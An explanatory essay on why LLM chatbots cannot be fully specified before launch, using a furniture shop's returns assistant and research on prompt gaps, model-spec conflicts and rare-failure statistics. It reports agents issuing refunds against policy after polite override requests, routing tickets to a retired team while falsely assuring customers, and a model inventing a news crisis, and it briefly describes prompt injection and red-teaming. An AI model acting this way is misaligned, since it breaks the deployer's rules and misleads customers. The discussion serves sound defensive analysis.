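# Why LLM chatbots cannot be fully specified before launch, and how to prepare for incidents afterwards

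## What an LLM chatbot is made of, and what can go wrong with it

A customer tells a furniture shop's support chatbot that her father ordered a sofa and died before it arrived. She would like to return it, but the return period ended three weeks ago. The shop has no rule for this situation, but the chatbot replies within seconds that she will get a full refund.

A chatbot is a program that people use by conversing with it. Companies and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions at any hour about orders, tickets, taxes or benefits. Many chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The customer uses an LLM application, which combines a model with the instructions, data sources, tools and filters around it. Two organisations are usually involved. The model provider trains and serves the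 model, and the deployer, here the furniture shop, offers the chatbot to the public. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

Older chatbots choose from replies written in advance. The designers list what customers are likely to want and write an approved reply or a short branching dialogue for each item. The program then tries to match each message to an item. It can pick the wrong reply, or find none and ask the customer to rephrase, but it can only send text the designers wrote. If there are two hundred replies, a lawyer can read all of them before launch.

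An LLM chatbot composes each reply on the spot. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, see this as a real advance, since earlier studies had trouble showing that scripted chatbots were any better than a page of frequently asked questions. But it also makes the replies hard for deployers to predict, and a lawyer cannot review them beforehand. Nor can anyone list all the questions users might ask. Models work in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different messages of twenty tokens. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to go through.

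Deployers can mix the two designs. Stanley and Lettie describe chatbots that send high-stakes questions to approved replies and leave the rest to the LLM. In the most cautious version, staff use the LLM only to help draft replies, which the organisation approves before any customer sees them. This avoids most of the problem, but the shop also loses most of the benefits it wanted from an LLM. In a mixed design, a program still has to identify the high-stakes questions, and it could easily classify the message about the sofa as an ordinary return.

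### Why the same question can get different answers

An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the software picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose "Your refund" can be followed only by "is", with a score of 2, or "may", with a score of 1. At T = 1 the software picks "is" about 73% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 88%. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two replies that differ at the third word can end up stating different policies.

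At T = 0, when the software always takes the top-scoring token, identical questions still often get different replies. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reviews earlier measurements that found this even on hosted services that engineers expect to be repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the effect to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The reply about the sofa may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server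 at that moment.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) put the same test questions to models repeatedly and counted how often the chosen answer changed. Answers were inconsistent for 13% to 21% of prompts on BBQ, a test of social bias, and for 6% to 13% on a second test, SafetyBench. The figures depended on whether the questions went through the public chat window or the API (the connection a deployer's software uses), and on whether the model could search the web. The margins of error are about five points either way, so the differences between settings are less certain than the overall level of inconsistency. Free-text answers leave more room for conflict. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a model answered twice whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use, makes a site safe. The two answers contradicted each other on what HTTPS guarantees,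 but both received high marks for quality.

Sampling mostly makes testing harder, because one good reply to a test question does not guarantee that the next will be good. Thinking Machines also described how to remove the rounding effect, so a deployer could in principle run a chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same text, but that would not make the reply right. *Ask Again* (2026), which measured how consistent the answers from AI answer services are, notes that a stable answer can be wrong and that a varying one can list several valid options. Even a perfectly repeatable chatbot would still be answering the sofa question for the first time.

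### The parts, and who controls them

When the customer presses "send", the application checks her message, adds its standing instructions, some documents and the conversation so far, and passes everything to the model as one long text. The application may carry out an action specified in the model's output. Then it checks the draft reply and displays it.

The provider trains **the model**, serves it and decides when to retire it. The deployer chooses which model to use and can usually adjust a few settings, but normally cannot correct a particular behavior in the model itself.

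The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation, such as the shop's name, the tone, a summary of the return policy and the subjects to avoid. The deployer can change it in minutes, which is convenient but hazardous. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes one added line, meant to shorten replies, that passed weeks of internal testing but still made the company's coding assistant worse.

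**Retrieved documents.** The model's training data does not include facts such as this week's delivery times, so many applications first search a collection of documents for relevant passages and add them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The deployer controls the collection, including any outdated policies still in it. If the search covers the open web, strangers write part of the input. Stanley and Lettie note that the search becomes less likely to find every relevant document as the collection grows, and that the model may misstate the documents it receives.

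**Conversation history.** Most models keep no memory between messages, so the application resends the earlier turns each time as part of the input. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that recurred across 100 conversations with Llama 3.1 and found that some got a different kind of answer depending on what came before them. This happened more often in conversations that stayed on one topic. The deployer's software stores and trims the history, but the user writes half the turns.

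**Tools.** A tool is a function that the model can call, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software executes it. Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that tools turn errors in text into effects in the outside world. For example, a chatbot that mistakenly promises the grieving customer a refund can also pay it if it has a refund tool. The deployer's most consequential choice is probably which tools to connect and what limits to put on them.

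**Input and output filters.** An input filter screens the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the draft reply. Some filters are simple word lists and others are models. A deployer can write its own filters or rent them from a cloud company, and the provider often runs others that the deployer cannot adjust. Stanley and Lettie found that filters detect some kinds of bad content better than others, and a filter for insults would not stop the refund.

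Because control is divided, the shop cannot inspect the model, and the provider does not know what the shop uses it for. Developers learn how customers use their models only if deployers monitor that use and pass the information on, according to earlier research cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST.

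### Specification, evaluation and incident

A specification states what the application must and must not do, precisely enough to judge an output by. That precision is the hard part. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "Treat customers fairly over returns" provides almost neither, and instructions to chatbots tend to be more like this second example.

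An evaluation runs the application on a set of inputs and scores the outputs. For example, a shop might collect 500 questions about returns and grade the chatbot's replies against its written policy. An evaluation can only be as precise as the specification it grades against.

An incident is an event in which the chatbot's behaviour causes, or could readily have caused, harm or a breach of duty. This includes near misses, such as a false promise that a clerk catches before the customer relies on it, and cases where no written rule covered the chatbot's behaviour. Usage varies, and Rao and colleagues record complaints that "AI incident" has no clear definition. Stanley and Lettie used a similar criterion when they searched a public database of AI failures. They kept 52 of 135 results, in which a system's output had led, or could lead, to a bad outcome, and excluded cases such as ordinary account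 break-ins, where the generated text played no part.

### Three kinds of trouble

In an outage, the chatbot is down or too slow to use. In a security breach, someone gets data or access they should not have. The sofa refund is a different kind of incident, in which the system did something its owner would not have wanted while it was running normally and nobody had broken in. Rao and colleagues make the same distinction in their categories for monitoring AI systems, which include separate ones for steady service, security, and whether the system still works as intended.

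Real cases can fall into more than one category. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's serving infrastructure that users experienced as worse answers. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page that the chatbot will read attacks security through the chatbot's behaviour. The distinction still matters in practice because most organisations already have people on call for outages and break-ins. In a 2026 post on incident response for AI, Microsoft warns that security teams classify events by confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that a harmful reply may fit none of these and end up under "other".

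Ordinary alarms have the same gap. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping large services running, recommends watching four measurements before any others: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the machines are to capacity. The sofa reply arrived on time, did not strain the machines, and carried the web's standard code for success. Google does count wrong content sent with a success code as an error, but adds that only an end-to-end test of the system can detect it. Engineers can write that test for an ordinary web page because they know what the page should contain, but a test for the sofa question would have required somebody to decide the right answer in advance.

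Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures silent, as opposed to loud ones that set off alarms. They were testing software that passes messages between applications and models when two processes handling the same conversation began to overwrite each other's copy of the history. Earlier turns vanished and the replies got worse, but the system reported every request as successful. The two engineers noticed only because they happened to be scoring how well the model stayed in character. Their catalogue has only five entries, and both silent ones are software bugs. They found no case of a model itself misbehaving that was documented well enough to include. The catalogue is good evidence that standard alarms miss bad content, but it doesn't show how often models produce it.

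*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on LLMs. In one, an error page got into the model's input, and the model turned it into a confident news digest about an invented crisis at a technology company. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output, and the system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of them. Wu studied a single system and included only silent failures, so the 70% describes how people find such failures, not how common they are. The finding fits Microsoft's warning that organisations may first hear of an incident from customer complaints or social media. A deployer can have an alarm that checks the replies themselves, but has to build it and decide what should trigger it.

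### Two versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that testing before launch cannot find every failure, which hardly anyone disputes. Stoica and colleagues note that describing and testing every behaviour is notoriously difficult for ordinary software too, and Rao and colleagues add that evaluations mostly take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. Testing is especially likely to miss failures that occur once in many thousands of conversations. But a deployer can accept all of this without changing anything, since every product ships with some undiscovered faults.

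The strong version of the claim is that full coverage is infeasible at any realistic budget, so a chatbot is unfinished without a way to notice, stop and repair its failures. Microsoft's advice rests on a similar assumption. The company advises organisations to decide before any crisis how they will learn of a problem, who will take charge and whom they must inform.

The second half of the strong version does not follow from the first. It also requires that the failures that get past careful instructions and testing be frequent or serious enough to justify a standing response, and for a chatbot that only recites opening hours they may not be. The response must also arrive in time to help. The shop can honour the refund, or apologise and explain. But someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may be beyond help before anyone at the deployer reads the conversation.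 For harms that fast, following the strong version alone would put the effort in the wrong place.

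## Why written instructions leave much of the behaviour undecided

The obvious remedy for the sofa refund is to write better instructions. Suppose the furniture shop tries, and gives its returns assistant this system prompt:

1. You are the returns assistant of a furniture shop. Only discuss returns, exchanges and refunds.
2. Be warm and helpful.
3. Keep replies under 80 words.
4. Customers can return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund.
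5. Customers cannot return made-to-order items.
6. If an item arrives damaged, offer a refund or a replacement.
7. The customer pays £40 for collection.
8. Ask for the order number before discussing an order.
9. Never discuss an order with anyone except the customer who placed it.
10. Settle the matter yourself if you can. Otherwise give the shop's phone number.

### Five customers

- "I've sat on the sofa twice and it's too firm. Can I send it back?" Nobody can judge a sofa without sitting on it, so "unused" might mean still in its wrapping, or it might just mean clean.
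- "My made-to-order wardrobe came with a cracked door." The shop refuses returns of made-to-order items and offers refunds on damaged ones. No line ranks one rule above the other.
- "The table arrived scratched and I want my money back. Who pays for collection?" Read literally, the customer pays £40 to return something the shop damaged.
- "Mum is in hospital and asked me to send her chair back. I have her order number." The son has the number, but he did not place the order. Turning him away is hardly warm or helpful.
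- "A drawer fell out of our new dresser and landed on my son's foot. He's fine. How do I return it?" This looks like the easiest of the five. The assistant arranges the return by itself, as instructed, and nobody at the shop learns that its dressers may be dangerous.

The shop can add an eleventh line for the grieving customer with the sofa that allows late returns when the buyer has died. This line still doesn't say how late a return can be, and the assistant cannot apply it anyway, because it is not allowed to discuss the father's order with his daughter. If the shop adds a twelfth line that makes an exception for relatives of dead buyers, anyone who has found an order number can get the details of a stranger's order by claiming that the stranger has died. A thirteenth line could require a death certificate, but asking for one is not very warm, and the assistant cannot check that the certificate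 is real.

One difficulty is the number of pairs of rules that could conflict. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten rules give 45 pairs and thirteen give 78. Most of those pairs never apply to the same message, but somebody has to find the ones that do.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy of a well-known test in which models act as airline and shop staff. Some were situations that no rule covered, or edge cases that the relevant rule left out. Others were rules that contradicted each other or relied on an undefined term. The subtlest involved rules that were clear individually but not when applied in sequence. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin, which leaves it unclear whether a passenger can upgrade first and then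 change the flight. When the test's maintainers revised it, they fixed affected tasks one at a time without changing the policy, and ended up allowing this workaround in one task and forbidding it in another. Cao points out that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks.

Rules can also fail by assuming too much. In *PolicyBank* (2026), a customer's office chair arrives broken and the customer wants another of the same model, but the exchange rule, read literally, requires a "different product option".

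### How models fill the gaps

An LLM will answer all five customers anyway, so a lot depends on how well it guesses. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured this for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They wrote prompts that stated 10 of these, then checked the outputs against all 20, using short programs and LLM graders whose verdicts matched human verdicts about 96% of the time.

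In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which explains why short prompts often seem to work. The share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and much lower for requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), as nearly all rules about returns do. The strongest of the three models tested met somewhat more unstated requirements than the weakest, so current models probably do better than these figures. But no model can work out the shop's bereavement policy if the shop has never decided on one.

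Gaps in instructions are also hard to notice from outside. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, on instructions that were incomplete or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only two points but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points, so a shop that counts resolved conversations would see almost no sign of the problem.

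In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI coding tools build customer-support agents from a fictional company's documents. In one version, they deleted the clause naming the team that handled a certain kind of request. The agents should have left the field alone or called a human, but those built by six of the seven tools failed every one of these tickets. They filled the gap with a team that appeared only in a retired note, sent the request there, and assured the customer that the request was on its way.

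Real policies leave models plenty of room to decide the same case differently. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 cases around ambiguities in Amazon's actual return policy, including the word "unused". It combined each case with ten simulated customers and ran the resulting 400 scenarios on four models, which could choose among outcomes such as a full refund, a gift card or a refusal. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. When a model was run again on the same scenario, it reached the same outcome between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model.

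The researchers picked these cases for their ambiguity, so ordinary returns would produce far more agreement. Two people who judged ten of the cases also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible, so the disagreement isn't simply a defect in the models. In all four models, agents with a "very helpful" persona refused refunds less often than agents with a "direct" one. An instruction to "be warm and helpful" therefore also affects refund decisions, although the shop manager who wrote it probably meant only to set the tone.

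### Why adding every rule doesn't work

A shop that states every requirement to keep the model from guessing badly may find that the model misses some of them. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. A few of the requirements conflicted, but many of those the models missed didn't obviously conflict with any other. When the researchers used a program to search for the best subset to state, accuracy rose by 3.8% on average and the prompts shrank by more than 40%, because models already met many of the dropped requirements by default.

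These models are from 2024, and newer ones handle longer instructions. But Devanathan and colleagues used a 2026 model, and most of the failures they found still occurred when the agent already had the rule it needed. In the worst case, customers who were not entitled to a refund politely asked for an exception, with lines such as "Please skip the usual steps and just issue it", and about nine in ten agents issued the refund. The same model had always ignored a crude hidden command to issue a $500 credit, so resistance to obvious attacks is a poor guide to how an assistant will handle polite requests for exceptions.

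### When the model changes underneath the prompt

A model's guesses about unstated requirements can also change when the provider replaces the model, which happens often and sometimes without a clear list of changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 on identical prompts. Most behaviour stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% of the comparisons showed some decline. Declines of more than 20% occurred in 5.9% of comparisons for unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

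A likely reason is that providers train each new model to follow instructions better, which helps with whatever the prompt states. But nobody preserves the defaults that a particular shop depends on. For example, the old model may always have told customers to keep their receipt. The shop never had to write that down, so nobody thinks to check it when the new model arrives.

Editing the prompt can have the same effect. Across different prompts, performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as performance on stated ones, so adding a line about collection charges might change how the assistant handles unrelated requests.

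Yang and colleagues recommend keeping one list of everything that matters, including what the prompt leaves out, and checking all of it whenever the model or prompt changes. This is much better than learning about problems from customers, but the list can only cover behaviour that someone has noticed. Checking also works best if the deployer can stay on the old model version while it tests the new one, which depends on its contract with the provider.

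### The labs' own rulebooks

Ten lines of instructions may be too few to count as a serious attempt. AI companies write much longer documents, with exceptions, worked examples and rules about which rule takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company's models should behave.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from four companies on more than 300,000 generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

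Models from different companies may disagree because their companies' specifications differ, so disagreement alone proves little about any one document. The researchers therefore had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five. The judges faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were most alike, and on 9.7% of those where they differed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. One recurring conflict was between assuming the user's best intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

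The judges also disagreed with each other, with any two agreeing on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge passed it because it contained no false statements. Another considered it inaccurate because it left out established science. Both readings of the specification are reasonable. The study used deliberately hard requests, so these percentages don't describe everyday use, but the results show that even graders can be unsure how to apply a long specification.

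In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of evidence is indirect. Models may disagree because of their training, and they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way, which hides it. They therefore examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec itself. They split it into 405 rules, which makes more than 80,000 pairs, and grouped rules that covered related behaviour and had equal authority. A model then searched each group for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied, no reply could satisfy both, and nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

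It reported 13, and human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer's software submits "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for translation and will process the output automatically. One rule requires the assistant to translate the sentence without comment, but another requires it to point out false premises. OpenAI's Model Spec team responded positively and began discussing the findings.

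Finding only five conflicts is evidence for careful drafting. Ranking the rules by authority resolves many conflicts, and OpenAI has been revising the Model Spec since 2024. But the search could have missed some conflicts, and it didn't look for vague wording or situations that no rule covers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company changes the document as it learns from real use, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) mentions new cases that still require specification. A furniture shop has far fewer people to draft and revise its instructions, although it also has far fewer subjects to cover.

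### Changing one's mind after seeing the answers

Often the owner doesn't yet fully know the standard they are trying to put into words. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals who use LLMs at work build automatic checks for a model's outputs. The model's task was to pull the names of people, companies and other entities out of 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept changing the criteria as they graded, an effect the researchers named criteria drift.

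Some participants added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they accepted lists in which most entries were proper nouns. Another had to think about whether "#Nike" should count as a name, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

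The researchers conclude that nobody can fix the criteria completely before judging outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in sessions of about an hour, and the study could not show whether the criteria stop drifting after a few hundred examples. Drift probably matters more for some rules than others. The shop's manager is unlikely to change the 30-day limit, but will very likely revise the shop's idea of a kind reply to someone whose father has just died after reading twenty such replies.

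### Contracts have the same problem

Lawyers and economists recognised decades ago that contracts have a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a complete contract as one that sets what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are never complete. The parties cannot imagine every situation, and writing down all the ones they can imagine costs too much. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or for a court to verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they will know more later and can renegotiate or let a judge decide.

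Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A human mover whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or at least feel ashamed. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms, since no designer can write them all in.

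LLM chatbots, which came after the paper, have weakened its argument in one respect. Models trained on a vast amount of human writing have learned that people dislike broken vases. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models met some requirements without instruction, and those requirements are a modest version of implied terms. But the shop did not choose these terms, and they can change with the next model. The chatbot also does not lose wages or a reputation when it gets one wrong. A human clerk who is unsure about the sofa can ask the manager, but the chatbot can do so only if someone has built a way for it to ask.

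Legal systems have institutions for deciding cases that the written law leaves open, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes borrowing from them. The proposal would limit how a model may interpret an unclear rule, much as legal doctrines limit judges, and add a procedure for refining vague rules. It does not aim to eliminate ambiguity, some of which reflects legitimate trade-offs.

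According to the contract literature, an incomplete contract can be the right choice if completing it would cost more than dealing with surprises as they come. Similarly, it may be reasonable for the shop to leave bereavement out of the prompt, as long as someone is there to deal with such cases when they arise.

### What better specifications can do

Stoica and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that some tasks are inherently ambiguous, such as writing a poem in Shakespeare's style, but argue that most ambiguity in prompts exists only because precise writing is hard. They want developers to make precision easier. A system could generate several answers to the same request and, where these differ, ask the user what they meant. It could also state its assumptions so that the user can correct them. Developers could write each prompt as if for a stranger who shares none of their background.

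They apply this to two well-known failures. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline eventually had to honour. To prevent this, they suggest checking answers against the written policy and asking the customer to clarify where needed. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, which a minimum price would have prevented.

The minimum price works very well as a fix because it is a single number that a program can check and conversation can't change. Checking answers against the policy also works, provided the policy contains the answer. It doesn't for the sofa, and asking the grieving daughter for more details would reveal more about her father without settling what the shop should do. Some evidence suggests that making such decisions helps. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, scores for following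 policy rose, though only by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

Although written instructions can't cover everything, a deployer should write down what it can decide, which will probably take much more than ten lines.

### Making the product narrower

A deployer can also reduce what the chatbot is able to do, so that fewer gaps matter. For the returns assistant, the main options look like this:

| Restriction | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
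|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers on sensitive subjects | Invented policy on those subjects | Questions that the software assigns to the wrong subject | Replies that ignore the customer's circumstances, and staff time to keep them current |
| Fixed flows for money and policy, in which ordinary code checks dates and order status | Refunds outside the rules, however politely the customer asks | Situations that the code's authors did not foresee | Sensible exceptions that a clerk would have made |
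| Limited tool permissions, such as looking up orders but not paying refunds | Direct damage to accounts and records | False promises, on which a customer may rely | A wait while a person completes the transaction |
| Handover to staff | Decisions by the chatbot in cases it passes on | Cases it fails to recognise as difficult | Wages, queues and no help at night |

The evidence for putting limits into code is fairly good. Both of the policies Cao examined had gaps, but only the gaps in the airline's policy affected the results. The retail software checked each request and allowed only one change per order, so the models could not act on an ambiguous reading. However, the airline's policy was also much more complicated, and with only two cases Cao could not separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the software checks. Complicated rules are also harder to turn into code, which limits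 where this remedy can be used.

In the tests by Devanathan and colleagues, the few agents that refused undeserved refunds mostly came from designs with step-by-step eligibility checks. Those designs were also among the best at resolving tickets overall, so the checks need not make an assistant less useful. The tests also support pausing before anything irreversible to ask a question such as "Is this the right order?", which requires one more message from the customer. When customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message, success fell to less than half its usual level, because many agents had already paid out or changed the record.

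Of the four restrictions, only handover passes the sofa question to somebody who can decide it. It is also the easiest to get wrong in either direction. If the assistant hands over too readily, the shop pays for a system that does little more than pass on messages. In the tests, customers who kept demanding a human often got one against the rules. If it hands over too rarely, staff don't see the hard cases it misses, which are likely to be those that look routine.

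With all four restrictions in place, the software can classify the message about the falling drawer as a routine return, confirm that the dresser is within its 30 days, and pass the request to a clerk who approves the refund, all without breaking a rule. The shop will then keep selling the dresser unless someone has put injuries on the handover list or the clerk happens to read the whole conversation.

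## Why testing before launch misses rare failures, and how far it can forecast them

Before launch, the shop can run the returns assistant on test messages and read the replies. Suppose it runs 10,000 test conversations and finds nothing wrong. That is strong evidence for some purposes, but the assistant could still fail hundreds of times a day if enough people use it.

### What a clean test result shows

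Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen conversation goes wrong. Each conversation goes right with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest plausible value of p, statisticians usually look for the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

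Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot passes n tests without a failure, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could be just within that limit and still fail about 300 times a day.

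| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures at a million conversations a day | Failures at 200 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 6,000 a day | About one a day |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 a day | One every 17 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | One a day | One every 14 years |

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in 1995, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for complications they had not yet seen. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Drug regulators apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The 300 failures a day are therefore the worst case that the tests leave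 open rather than a forecast.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the same arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the best-known sets, its harm rate could still be 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would get a clean result 59% of the time. These sets are much too small for rare failures, but Kaur argues against dismissing them because they work for common ones. A set of 299 prompts is enough to catch a 1% failure rate 95% of the time, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

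The rule also requires the tests to be independent, but they often aren't, because testers tend to write a few hundred questions and then produce variants of each. A model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. The usual correction divides the number of tests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per question and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. If the shop's 10,000 tests are 25 variants each of 400 questions, and ρ is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 2,900 independent tests. The worst case then rises from 300 failures a day to about 1,000. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but related tests always make a clean result less informative.

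Testers can do better than random sampling by using a red team, a group of people or programs that deliberately tries to make a system fail. Kaur imagines a red team that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team tries once and fails, the result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses in an ordinary test for a one-in-1,000 harm. These figures are illustrative, and almost no laboratory publishes how often its red team succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also points out that red teaming shows where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. A deployer needs to know both, because a failure that takes an expert a week to produce calls for a different response from one that ten customers will run into tomorrow.

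### An older version of the argument

Engineers had this problem with ordinary software long before chatbots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

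Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the approach practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how quickly the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs from six experimental programs. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years per program.

A returns assistant doesn't need to be that reliable. The paper also describes an exception that helps small deployers. If a system receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly, testers can run through years of use in a short time. Flight software is hard to test much faster than real time because it reads new inputs at least ten times a second. The shop's assistant is somewhat closer to the exception, since it handles 200 conversations a day, or 73,000 a year, and a computer could probably simulate that many in a night. If all of them went well, the rule of three would give an upper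 bound of about three failures a year.

So for a small shop, the number of tests is probably not the main obstacle. Butler and Finelli add that testers must determine whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. The shop would have to judge 73,000 conversations against a policy that doesn't cover all of them. The simulated customers would also have to behave like real ones.

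### Forecasting from failures that nearly happened

Chatbots draw their replies at random, so a question that gets a safe reply today may have a 1% chance of getting an unsafe one tomorrow, or a one-in-a-billion chance. A test that records only pass or fail doesn't distinguish between the two. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama 3.1 8B always took the highest-scoring token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead drew 10,000 random replies to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

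Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Suppose users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, and each query gets one reply. All the replies are fine with probability (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). The aggregate risk, the probability that at least one reply shows the behaviour, is therefore

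1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the aggregate risk is 63%, although a single test of any one of them would almost certainly pass. When all n queries have the same probability p, the formula for aggregate risk becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, which Butler and Finelli used.

In practice the probabilities vary enormously, and much of the risk often comes from a few queries. The developer therefore needs to know how dangerous the worst queries will be among a hundred or a thousand times as many queries as it tested. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. A probability of one in a million gives −2.63, and 50% gives 0.37.

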